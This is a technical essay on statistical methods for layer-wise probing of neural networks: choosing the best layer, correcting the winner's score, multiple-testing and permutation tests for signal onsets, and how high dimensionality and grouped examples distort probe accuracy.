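A better answer to "which layer?" is often a list. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed a procedure for economic forecasting models that also works for layers:

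1. Start with all the layers.
2. Use paired differences to test whether every layer still in the set has the same true score.
3. If the test rejects equality, remove the layer that looks worst and test again.
4. When the test no longer rejects equality, stop and report the layers that remain.

With enough data, a 95% set contains every layer that is truly best, including ties, at least 95% of the time. Errors don't accumulate over repeated tests, because the procedure stops the first time a test fails to reject. With little data, the procedure stops early and the set stays large. Hansen and colleagues consider this a strength, since the set should be large when the data can't separate the candidates.

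In *Winners with Confidence*, Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) compared each candidate with the best of the others. Choosing the best of the others on the same items used for the comparison would bias the result, because the top scorer among 31 equally good layers will usually beat the layer under test by chance. They therefore considered choosing it on all items but one, comparing on the item left out, and repeating this for every item. That also failed when candidates were nearly tied, because changing a single item could change which candidate was chosen, and the test statistic no longer followed a normal distribution.

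Their solution replaces the single rival with a weighted average of all rivals. Each rival's weight is proportional to exp(−λ × error rate), with the error rate measured on other items. A larger λ favours the best rivals more strongly, but no single item can change the weights much. A layer leaves the set if its error rate exceeds this average by more than 1.645 standard errors. The average's true error rate can't be lower than the best rival's, so the method still limits the chance of removing a layer that really is best.

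Zhang and colleagues applied several methods to classifiers that students submitted to two class competitions. The table gives the average number of classifiers left in each 95% set.

| Classifiers | Test items | Zhang and colleagues | Bonferroni | Model confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 183 | 31.6 | 41 | 43 |
| 39 | 1,236 | 25.3 | 30 | 37 |

Even with more than a thousand items, the most selective method kept about two thirds of the candidates. The methods' results differ partly because their guarantees differ. The model confidence set is designed to include all the tied winners together, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method guarantees a 95% chance of including each winner considered separately, which allows a shorter list.

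Unlike student classifiers, neighbouring layers closely resemble each other. This can help, because a small but consistent gap between two similar layers is easy to detect in a paired comparison. However, *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) points out that an assumption behind the method may fail when candidates are highly correlated. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues with correlations up to about 0.99, the method still kept the true best candidate at the promised rate, but this result covers only one setting.

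The R package *argminCS* computes these sets from a table with one row per item and one column per candidate. It looks for the lowest average, so a researcher should enter 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

A rougher version needs only paired differences. It drops a layer if any other layer scores significantly higher in a one-sided test at 0.05/31. With 200 items and 10% disagreement, this keeps every layer within about 6.6 points of the top score. In the running example, it would normally keep the whole plateau, so the data might support the claim that the best layer is somewhere in the middle, but not that it is layer 17.

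### Correcting the winner's score

A confidence set shows the uncertainty about which layer is best, but not about that layer's score. Choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on the rest gives a fair estimate of the score, but leaves less data for each step. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed intervals for the winner's true score that use the same data for selection and estimation.

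Their conditional method takes into account that the winner must have scored above the runner-up. Suppose the best layer scores 0.77 and the next best 0.75, each with a standard error of 0.032. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the errors are independent, although layer scores are usually correlated and the method can handle that too. The best layer had to score above 0.75 to win, so the method compares 0.77 with a normal distribution cut off below 0.75. It then finds the true score that would put 0.77 at the median of what remains. That true score is about 0.746. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is as likely to be too high as too low. If the runner-up had scored only 0.69, the corrected estimate would be 0.770, almost the same as the observed score.

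Conditional intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In the first case, the conditional 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 from the ordinary formula. *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that these intervals can become infinitely long when the leading candidates are close, so the method is least precise on a plateau, where selection inflation is worst.

Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid, which keeps the conditional interval inside a second interval wide enough to cover the true scores of all candidate layers at once. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid's guarantee is weaker. The hybrid interval contains the winning layer's true score 95% of the time on average over whichever layer wins, but not necessarily 95% of the time when layer 17 wins. That is probably good enough for most layer sweeps. Held-out selection is still simpler when examples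 are easy to get.

### Bands around the whole curve

Most plots show a separate 95% interval at each layer. Each interval misses its layer's true score 5% of the time, so with 32 layers, the chance that at least one interval misses is higher than 5%. A simultaneous band is wider and contains the true scores of all the layers in 95% of experiments.

To build a simultaneous 95% confidence band around the curve, a researcher resamples the items with replacement, keeping each item's results for all layers together, and recomputes the curve. For each resample, they record the largest deviation from the original curve at any layer, in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest deviations replaces the usual 1.96. For 32 layers, it is about 3.2 if the layers' errors are independent and about 2.5 if the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.9.

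This band still includes the shared noise that moves the whole curve up or down. To test the claim that a middle layer beats the last, it is better to plot each layer's score minus the last layer's and put the band around the differences. Any layer whose band lies entirely above zero beats the last layer, and the researcher can check all 31 differences without further correction. If all layers are about equally correlated, the multiplier is about 3. In the running example with 10% disagreement, the band then extends 6.7 points above and below each difference.

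### Average depth instead of a peak

Some researchers avoid the peak and summarise a curve by an average depth. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on a weighted mix of all of BERT's layers and let training set the weights. Their centre of gravity is

Σ l × s(l),

where s(l) is the weight on layer l and the weights add up to 1. It came earlier for tagging parts of speech than for working out which phrases refer to the same thing. They concluded that BERT handles language in roughly the order of a traditional processing pipeline, with grammar before meaning.

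An accuracy-weighted average depth is much more stable than the position of the peak. In the earlier example, accuracy is level at 0.70 from layer 12 to layer 28. If each layer's own noise is about one percentage point, the position of the highest score varies across repeated test sets with a standard deviation of nearly five layers. The average depth of these 17 layers, with each weighted by how far its accuracy exceeds 0.5, stays near layer 20 and varies by less than a tenth of a layer.

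However, this precision doesn't mean that layer 20 is special. In a 24-layer network, a property has its centre at 12.5 if it is equally readable at every layer, at layers 12 and 13 only, or at layers 1 and 24 only. A shift in the centre between two tasks can be real even if neither task has a best layer. The mixing weights have another weakness, because training can move weight between similar neighbouring layers with little effect on the probe's score.

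Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of the layers. Using a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than depth alone provides. The centre of gravity is an average over layers, so even a small standard error on it can't show whether depth was the right thing to measure.

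## How should one test many correlated layers for a signal and its onset?

Researchers who ask which layer is best assume that some layer carries the property. When the signal is faint, they must first establish this by testing every layer's score against chance. They usually use the same tests to identify the first layer where the property is readable.

Suppose that no layer of the 32-layer model carries any signal, and that each layer has a 5% chance of passing its test anyway. If the layers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one layer passes is

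1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

On average, 1.6 layers pass by chance, and they can be anywhere in the network. If a researcher reports the first of them as the onset, both the signal and its onset are false.

Correlation between layers lowers the 81% chance that at least one layer passes, because a lucky test set raises the scores of many layers at once. If the errors of every pair of layers have a correlation of 0.9, at least one layer passes in about 15% of experiments. But the average number of false positives is still 1.6 per experiment, so when any layer passes, about ten others tend to pass with it, which looks far more convincing than a single layer passing alone.

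### Corrections that use only the p-values

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. Testing each of the 32 layers at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/32, or 0.0016, keeps this rate at or below 5%. In the running example, a layer then needs 122 of the 200 test items right, instead of the 113 needed for a single test. Bonferroni works however the errors are correlated, but it is too strict when they are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, it gives a false positive in under 1% of experiments, and a threshold of 116 items would have been enough to keep the rate at or below 5%.

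Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer layers. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. If 24 layers pass, the threshold for the next is 0.05/8, or about 0.006.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/32, and accepts the k layers with the smallest p-values. This detects more layers, but it is a poor choice for onset claims. Suppose layers 9 to 32 carry a strong signal and layers 1 to 8 carry none. The 24 strong layers have the smallest p-values, so an early layer passes if its p-value is at most 0.05 × 25/32, or about 0.039. With independent errors, at least one of the eight early layers passes in about 27% of experiments,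 which makes the estimated onset too early. On average, false positives still make up only a little over 1% of the layers that pass, which is within the 5% limit.

A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any correlation. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/32, which is about 4.1. In this example it cuts the 27% to about 7%.

Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, distinguishes weak from strong control of the family-wise error rate. Weak control limits this rate only when there is no effect anywhere. Strong control limits it among the tests that have no effect, even when other tests have one. An onset claim needs strong control because it assumes that the later layers have an effect. Bonferroni and Holm provide strong control, but Benjamini–Hochberg does not.

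### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test can provide strong control without Bonferroni's excess caution. The researcher doesn't have to know how the layers are correlated, because the shuffled data have the same correlations. The version for many tests comes from brain imaging, where a scan contains thousands of small volumes to test, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction. For a layer sweep, the max-statistic test works like this:

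1. Shuffle the labels once across the examples.
2. Refit the probe at every layer with those shuffled labels, repeating any tuning that uses labels, and score it as usual.
3. Keep only the highest of the 32 scores.
4. Repeat with new shuffles until there are B of these maxima.
5. Give each layer the p-value (1 + the number of maxima at least as high as its real score)/(B + 1).

A shuffled curve gives a false positive in at least one layer exactly when its maximum passes the threshold. If only 5% of the maxima pass the threshold, the chance of any false positive across all 32 layers is therefore 5%. With a correlation of 0.9 between layers, this threshold is about 116 correct out of 200 items.

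Step 2 has to use the same shuffle at every layer. With a separate shuffle for each layer, the layers' null scores would be nearly independent, and the highest of them would usually be too high. The threshold would rise towards Bonferroni's 122 items, and the test would miss faint signals. Separate shuffles cause the opposite error if the researcher looks for several layers in a row above a threshold. Independent null scores rarely stay high for several layers, so the researcher would greatly underestimate how often this rule gives false positives.

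Taking the highest raw score also assumes that chance scores are about the same at every layer. If shuffled labels give higher or more variable scores at layer 30 than at layer 5, layer 30 will supply most of the maxima, and the threshold will be too strict for layer 5. Standardising each layer's scores before taking the maximum addresses this. *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics during sustained conscious visual perception*, a study of brain recordings, does the same for time points, subtracting the permutation mean at each one and dividing by the permutation standard deviation.

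Passing the test shows that a probe can predict the labels from the activations. A network with random weights can pass too, so passing doesn't show that a network has learned anything.

### Which labels may change places

Shuffling labels is valid only if they could have been swapped without changing anything else about the data. This condition often fails when examples come in groups. Suppose some film reviewers like almost everything and others like almost nothing. A probe that detects a reviewer's style can then predict the sentiment of their reviews quite well. A shuffle across all reviews breaks the link between reviewer and label, so the probe's real score will beat the shuffled scores even if it detects no sentiment. Shuffling only within each reviewer's reviews keeps that link in the null scores.

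In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) probed Boltz-1, a network that predicts the joint structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Their label was whether each residue, one unit of the protein chain, lines a pocket where another molecule binds. To set the threshold, they shuffled the labels within each protein, which preserved its share of pocket residues. Shuffling across proteins would have changed those shares and made the threshold too low.

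If all examples in a group have the same label, shuffling within the group changes nothing. In the EEG data on Alzheimer's disease, for instance, every recording window from a patient has the label "patient". The researcher then has to shuffle the diagnoses between people, which leaves few possible assignments when there are few people. *Analyzing Event-Related Transients* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Clifford and McNally, 2020) points out that two groups of four allow only 70 assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/70, or 0.014. This limit stays the same even with thousands of recording windows per person.

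### How many shuffles?

The number of shuffles, B, also limits how small a p-value can be, with a minimum of 1/(B + 1). If the labels carry no information, the real labelling behaves like one more random shuffle. Its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1). The formula in step 5 adds one to both counts for this reason. Otherwise, a real score higher than every shuffled score would have a p-value of zero.

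With 100 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough for the max-statistic test, which already corrects for the number of layers. Running a separate permutation test at each layer and applying Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.0016, so no layer can pass with fewer than 639 shuffles, however strong its signal.

More shuffles also make the p-value more precise. If the true value is 0.05, an estimate from 1,000 shuffles has a standard error of 0.007. *Dynamic relationships between spontaneous and evoked electrophysiological activity* cites published analyses that used between 1,000 and 10,000 shuffles. Running 1,000 shuffles for each of 32 layers requires 32,000 probe fits.

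### Adding up neighbouring layers

The max-statistic test depends on the highest-scoring layer, so it can miss a weak signal that persists over ten layers. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, describe a test that combines neighbouring results. Their example uses one person's brain activity, recorded while listening to sentences with a sensible or a senseless last word. A single sensor gives 600 time points to compare, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00008 at each.

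A cluster-based permutation test starts with a cut-off for the score at each layer, such as the level that 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The researcher groups adjacent layers above the cut-off into clusters, adds up the standardised scores within each cluster, and keeps the largest sum. They do the same for every shuffled curve and compare the real sum with those from the shuffled curves. Ten adjacent layers with moderately high scores can then be significant as a cluster even if none of them would be significant alone.

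The cut-off affects which signals the test can detect, and a high one misses signals that are weak but spread across many layers. It doesn't affect the false positive rate, provided the researcher fixes it before seeing the result and applies the same cut-off to the shuffled curves.

A cluster from layer 9 to layer 20 is not evidence that the signal starts at layer 9. The p-value is for the sum over the whole cluster, and it tests the hypothesis that there is no signal at any layer. If the signal starts at layer 11 but layers 9 and 10 are high by chance, they join the cluster and increase its sum. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect…*, criticised researchers for inferring onsets and offsets from such clusters. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends reporting a significant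 difference between two conditions, not a significant cluster between two time points. The equivalent for a layer sweep is to report that the property is readable somewhere in the network.

### How far off are the onsets?

Rousselet measured the errors that result when researchers read onsets from these tests anyway. He simulated brain recordings with a signal that begins at 160 milliseconds, rises smoothly and peaks at 250. In each of 10,000 runs, he compared 50 trials that contained the signal with 50 that didn't, and took the first significant time point as the onset. The table shows the median error and the share of estimated onsets that came before the true one.

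| Method | Median error | Too early |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 ms late | 32.3% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 40 ms late | 5.4% |
| Cluster test | 34 ms late | 0.3% |
| Cluster-depth test | 40 ms late | 3.0% |
| Max-statistic test | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 5.6% |

The cluster-depth test is a newer variant that gives each position within a cluster its own p-value. Change-point detection estimates where the mean and variance of the whole curve change, rather than testing single time points.

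Every method detects the onset late on average, because a signal that rises from zero is at first too weak to detect. Benjamini–Hochberg has the smallest median error but is too early in almost a third of the runs, for the reason shown in the example with eight empty layers. The cluster test does surprisingly well here. Sassenhagen and Draschkow found it too early in more than 20% of their simulated runs, compared with 0.3% in Rousselet's. They used noise from a real recording and many electrodes, while he used artificial noise and a single electrode. He also discarded any cluster that began at time zero. His 0.3% is therefore probably optimistic for real data.

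Suppose layer 14 is the first to pass the max-statistic test. If the property became readable only at a later layer, layer 14 would be a false positive, and the test produces one or more false positives in at most 5% of experiments. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the property becomes readable at or before layer 14. This doesn't show that the property is unreadable at layer 13, because that layer may have missed the threshold by one test item.

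Rousselet objects more generally that an onset is a change from no effect to a lasting effect, and a list of separate tests never compares the two stretches. To claim that something happens between layers 13 and 14, a researcher would need to test the difference between them, for example with the paired comparison used for ranking layers. Change-point detection looks for the change directly and had the lowest average error in his simulation. But he told the algorithm to find two change points in data that did contain a signal, and he warns that it would report spurious onsets without one. The simulation also had 251 time points, many more than most networks have layers.

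### Several layers in a row

A popular safeguard is to require a run of consecutive layers above the threshold and to count the first as the onset. This protects less against noise when the layers are correlated. Noise seldom pushes three independent layers in a row over the threshold, but in a residual stream, a chance pattern that raises the score at layer 6 mostly persists at layer 7 and can raise the score there too.

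The same problem arises in fluorescence recordings of brain activity. Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues simulated noisy recordings in which the fastest remaining fluctuations lasted about five time points. Requiring a run of three significant points lowered the family-wise error rate, though not to the intended level, which a run of five did reach. The run has to outlast the noise fluctuations, so the required length depends on the data.

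Rahimimovassagh and colleagues checked the rule for layer-wise curves. They first simulated 200 proteins passing through a network of 65 stages, and added a pocket signal from a known stage onwards. The noise at each stage was partly a copy of the noise before it:

noise(l) = ρ × noise(l−1) + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh noise(l).

They chose ρ = 0.9 to resemble a transformer. At that value, stages ten apart still have a correlation of 0.35. They also ran ρ = 0, where every stage has its own noise. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which for random guessing is about the share of positive examples, here 12%.

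A strong signal starting at stage 20 gave an estimated onset of exactly 20 in every version. For a weak signal starting at the same stage, a rule requiring three consecutive stages above the threshold put the onset at stage 22 with independent noise and at stage 1 with correlated noise (ρ = 0.9). The weak curve ranged only from 0.122 to 0.164 and the threshold was 0.132, so correlated noise could easily push three early stages above it. Requiring five consecutive stages moved the estimate back to 20.

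They also resampled the proteins to get a 95% interval for each onset. Every resample of the weak signal returned an onset, so the only sign of trouble was the width of the interval, which ran from stage 0 to stage 22. The interval was just as wide under the five-stage rule that gave the correct answer. Since they report one simulated dataset per scenario, the exactly correct estimate of stage 20 and the size of the 19-stage error may both be partly due to luck.

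### False alarms in a real network

The stronger evidence comes from Boltz-1. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues probed all 48 layers using 1,820 proteins published after the model's training cutoff, with 534 held out for testing. They shuffled the labels 100 times, using the same shuffle at every layer, to get 100 null curves that contain no signal but keep the real correlation between layers. The threshold at each layer was the fifth-highest of its 100 null scores.

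To count false alarms fairly, they tested each null curve against thresholds computed from the other 99. They did this for four groups of test proteins. The last column of the table shows what we would expect from 48 independent layers.

| Layers required in a row | Null curves with a false onset | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
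| 4 | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4–7% | 0.001% |

Correlation between layers makes false onsets rarer when the onset rule requires only one significant layer, but much more common when it requires a run of them. A rule that requires three significant layers in a row gives a false onset about 20 to 30 times as often as it would if the layers were independent.

The 70% in the first row gives a rough idea of how many separate tests the 48 layers amount to. If k independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false positive 70% of the time, then

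1 − 0.95ᵏ = 0.70, so k = ln 0.30/ln 0.95 ≈ 23.

But the count of 23 equivalent independent tests applies only to whether any layer passes. It doesn't account for false alarms coming in blocks, since three passes in a row would be even rarer with 23 independent tests than with 48. In this method, exactly five of the 100 null curves pass at each of the 48 layers, which makes 240 passes in total. These are spread over about 70 curves, so a curve with any false alarm has about 3.4 on average.

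These rates come from only 100 shuffles. A measured rate of 6% has a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%, so the five-layer rule's true rate may be somewhat higher than measured. The three-layer rule's excess is harder to attribute to chance, since even the lowest of its four rates, 12%, has an interval that starts above 6%.

The study covers one real network, for which a run of five layers was suitable. A network with more layers, or smaller changes from one layer to the next, could need a longer run. To find the right length, a researcher can make null curves for their own network and increase the required run until about 5% of those curves produce an onset. They should do this before looking at the real curve.

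Even a well-chosen run length protects mainly against onset estimates that are far too early. If the signal begins at layer 20 and layer 19 passes the test by chance, which happens about 5% of the time, the run starts at layer 19. The null curves can't show this error because they contain no real signal for a false positive to extend.

When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues applied the five-layer rule to the real labels, all 48 layers passed in all four groups. The onset was therefore the first layer in every group, which left no differences for their planned comparison between groups. The Boltz-1 experiment thus tested how often the rule gives a false onset, but not how accurately it locates a real one.

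### Weak signals look late

A difference in signal strength can make one property's onset appear later than another's, even when both become readable at the same layer. Researchers often conclude from such a gap that the network works out one property before the other. Suppose two properties both become readable just after layer 10, with true accuracy rising from 0.50 by two percentage points per layer for property A and one point for property B. With 200 test items and a threshold of 0.58, A passes at layer 14 and B at layer 18. With 2,000 items the threshold falls to about 0.525, and they pass at layers 12 and 13, so the gap shrinks from four layers to one.

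The documentation of FieldTrip, software for analysing EEG recordings, gives the same warning about time. The test statistic grows with the square root of the number of trials, so in a finite experiment the first significant time point always comes later than the true onset, and much later if the experiment is small. Rousselet notes that comparing onsets between two groups can cancel this bias, but only if their signals have similar strength and shape.

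Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated pairs of datasets to see how much a difference in signal strength alone can delay the measured onset. The datasets in each pair had the same proteins, noise and true onset and differed only in signal strength, so any gap between their measured onsets came from strength. They planned to interpret a gap in the real data as a difference in timing only if it was larger than the simulated one.

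On real data, a similar check is to flip a random quarter of the test labels for a yes/no property, which halves every layer's expected margin over 50% accuracy. In the example, this gives A the same expected curve as B. If A's onset then moves to about layer 18, the original gap between the two onsets is not evidence of a difference in timing.

### The depth of 90% of the gain

Because an onset may not exist, or may fall at the first layer everywhere, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had chosen a second measure in advance. It is the first layer l that satisfies

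score(l) ≥ score(first) + 0.9 × (highest score − score(first)).

This method resembles the earliest-informative-layer rule, except that it measures the gain from the first layer's score instead of from chance. It still works when every layer passes the significance test. It also avoids one simple way of confusing signal strength with onset, because two curves that differ only by a vertical stretch or shift reach 90% of their gain at the same layer.

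The layer where a score reaches 90% of its total gain doesn't show where a property first becomes readable, since most of the gain has happened by then. It also depends on the highest score, which is inflated because it was picked as the maximum. A stronger signal often changes the shape of the curve as well as its height, which can move the 90% layer. Suppose the distance between the two classes, in standard deviations, grows linearly from zero at the input to 4 at layer 20 for one property, and to 1 for another. If the probe's outputs follow a normal distribution within each class, the AUROC at distance d is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The strong property's AUROC flattens out near 1 and reaches 90% of its gain at layer 12. The weak property's AUROC rises almost in a straight line to 0.76 and reaches 90% of its gain at layer 18, even though both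 signals grow on the same schedule.

In Boltz-1, the last of the four groups to reach 90% of its gain was proteins from familiar families with unfamiliar pockets, where "familiar" means similar to something published before the training cut-off. With the network's vectors for single residues, this group reached that point at layer 22, and the others at layers 14, 15 and 17. It was also last with the vectors for pairs of residues (layer 27) and with both kinds together (layer 26), but the order of the other three groups changed each time.

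The same group had the weakest signal, with a peak score of 0.27, while the others peaked between 0.48 and 0.61. For the single-residue vectors, the order of the four groups by depth is the reverse of their order by peak score. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues give no intervals for these depths. The network may need more layers to process unfamiliar pockets in familiar families, but a weaker signal that builds up at the same layers could produce similar depths.

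## What can a probe show when activations have more dimensions than there are examples?

The training set, like the test set, can distort a layer-wise curve, because a linear probe needs a weight for every dimension of the activations. The model in the running example has a width of 4,096, so a probe trained on 500 labelled items has more than eight times as many weights as items.

### A probe that fits any labels

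In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover counted the labellings that a linear classifier can fit. Take n points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which makes 2ⁿ possible labellings. A linear probe with a constant term fits a labelling if some flat boundary separates the two groups perfectly. The number of labellings it can fit is

C(n, d) = 2 × Σ (n−1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to d.

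The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. With three points in a plane, it gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every labelling. With four points, it gives 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the four points are the corners of a square, adjacent corners have different labels in the two exceptions. With six points, it gives 32 of the 64.

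In general, a linear probe on d-dimensional activations can fit every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half of the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For d = 4,096, these thresholds are 4,097 and 8,194 points. Under the normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, the probe can fit almost every labelling of 7,500 points but almost none of 9,000.

The probe with 500 training items can therefore fit any labels, even random ones, at every layer, so its perfect training accuracy does not show whether a layer encodes the property.

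Cover also found that a new point's label is probably ambiguous unless the training points outnumber the capacity, 2(d + 1). Here a 501st item is always ambiguous, because some boundaries that fit the first 500 perfectly put it on one side and others put it on the other. The fitting procedure determines which boundary the probe uses, for instance by penalizing large weights. Such a probe can still do well on held-out items, and a high held-out score is evidence of a signal. But the score depends on the fitting procedure and the number of training items as well as on the layer.

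### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve plots a probe's held-out score against the number of training examples. Its steepness depends partly on the effective dimension, the number of directions over which the activations really vary. A common measure is the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, meaning the variance along one of its principal directions. If the activations vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k.

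Suppose that within each class the activations vary in k directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and that the centres of the two classes are a distance Δ apart. A simple probe assigns each new item to the class whose average training activation is nearer. With n training examples, half from each class, its expected accuracy is about

Φ((Δ/2) / √(1 + 4k/(nΔ²))).

The term 4k/n is the squared error in the estimated difference between the class averages. It grows with k because every direction adds some error. Suppose layer A has k = 20 and Δ = 1.6, and layer B has k = 400 and Δ = 2.

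| Training examples | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 624 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Suppose probes on layer A score five points higher than probes on layer B when trained on 200 examples, but three points lower when trained on 2,000. Layer A's lead with the smaller training set is bias, not noise, so repeating the experiment wouldn't remove it. Choosing the layer on held-out data wouldn't either, because layer A really is better for a probe trained on 200 examples. But it would be a mistake to conclude that layer A carries more information about the property.

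Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured such reversals in real representations. They probed ELMo, an older language model with an embedding layer (layer 0) and two layers above it, for parts of speech, and scored each probe by its average loss on validation data (lower is better). With 461 labelled examples, layer 2 had a higher loss than layer 0 (0.87 against 0.75), but with 474,838 examples it had a lower loss (0.09 against 0.17). Layer 1 had the lowest loss at both sizes, though with 461 examples its loss was only 0.01 below layer 0's.

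In their other experiment, which compared three representations of handwritten digits, the best representation with 60 examples was the worst with 31,936. In a deep model, neighbouring layers probably have similar learning curves, so reversals in ranking are more likely between distant layers, such as an early layer and a middle one.

To check whether the best-scoring layer depends on the amount of training data, a researcher can repeat the layer sweep with a quarter, a half and all of the data, using the same test set. If the peak moves, or if the gap between it and another layer's score is still shrinking as data is added, the result holds only for the training size used.

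In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a worst-case bound from learning theory to calculate how many training examples a probe needs. They concluded that 40,000 independent examples bring a probe on 4,096-dimensional vectors within five points of the best possible accuracy. But the bound depends on the number of possible probes, which they undercounted. A probe has 4,097 weights, each stored as one of 2³² numbers, so there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, not the 2³² × 4,097 they used. With the correct count, the bound requires about 73 million examples.

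Probes need far fewer examples in practice than the bound suggests. *OOD-Probe* (2022) applied the method as published and calculated that a margin of two points would require 230,000 to 270,000 examples, but most of its probes stopped improving with much less data. Measured learning curves are therefore a better guide than the bound to how much data a probe needs.

### More data can make a probe worse

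A probe trained without a penalty on large weights can become less accurate as training examples are added. The table gives the approximate expected accuracy at layer B, where d is effectively 400, for a researcher who codes the two labels as +1 and −1 and fits the weights by least squares. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, the software returns the one with the smallest norm. The last column shows the class-average probe from before. Least squares with a very strong penalty approaches the same probe when the classes are balanced.

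| Training examples | No penalty | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 390 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 400 | close to 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

When the number of training examples n is close to the number of dimensions d, there is essentially only one way for the probe to fit every example exactly. By chance, the training examples hardly vary in some directions, and an exact fit needs very large weights there. Those weights amplify irrelevant variation in new examples. With fewer examples, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest weights overall avoids this problem. With many more examples than dimensions, the probe can't fit them all exactly, and the noise in individual examples averages out.

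The error peak depends on the number of directions in which the activations vary, so it can fall at a different sample size at each layer even though every layer has the same width. With 400 examples and no penalty, layer A scores 0.77 and layer B is close to guessing. With the strong penalty, they score 0.78 and 0.76, so most of layer A's apparent 27-point advantage comes from the fitting method.

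Logistic regression has a related problem when the training items are perfectly separable. Its weights keep growing until the software stops, so the maximum number of iterations acts as a penalty that the researcher did not choose.

Tuning the penalty at a single layer is not enough. At layer A, a strong penalty improves the score by less than a point, so a researcher who tuned it there could easily choose a weak one and get a much worse score at layer B. The strongest penalty works in this example because the activations vary equally in all 400 directions, but it can suppress a signal in a direction where they vary little. The same penalty also has a different effect where activation norms are larger.

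The researcher should therefore choose the penalty separately at each layer, by cross-validation within the training set. The range of penalties tried should be wide enough that the best one isn't at either end.

### What counts as an example

The number of rows in a dataset can greatly overstate the number of independent examples. Suppose a researcher probes 2,000 tokens, 40 from each of 50 texts. Tokens from one text share a topic and a style, so the probe tends to be right or wrong on many of them together. If r is the correlation between the probe's errors on two tokens from the same text, and m is the number of tokens per text, the effective sample size is

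n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

With r = 0.2, the effective sample size is 2,000/8.8, or about 227. For an accuracy of 0.70, the standard error rises from one percentage point to three. Resampling whole texts gives a confidence interval that accounts for the correlation within texts without an estimate of r.

Grouping tokens by text causes a worse error if the researcher splits the tokens randomly into training and test sets. Suppose each text's label is decided by a coin flip. Cover's theorem implies that a probe can separate the average activations of 50 texts into any two groups, so it can learn each text's label. It may then score far above 50% on held-out tokens from the same texts, although it would only be guessing on a new text. This spurious gain depends on how clearly each layer distinguishes the texts, so it can create a false peak in the scores across layers.

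The remedy is to keep each text entirely in either the training set or the test set. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) gives the same advice for brain scans, where a classifier can recognise the person instead of the condition.

Examples built from templates can be grouped both by template and by the word or name inserted into it. If 20 sentence templates are each filled with the same 100 city names, holding out templates still leaves every city in the training set. For a label that belongs to the city, such as its continent, the researcher has to hold out cities. To claim that the probe also works for new wording, they have to hold out templates too.

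### How large are the errors in small samples?

Varoquaux measured how much cross-validated accuracy differs from true accuracy. He drew samples from two overlapping classes, trained a linear classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. He used these simulations and results from real brain scans to estimate rough bounds that contain 90% of the errors.

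| Samples | Error in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

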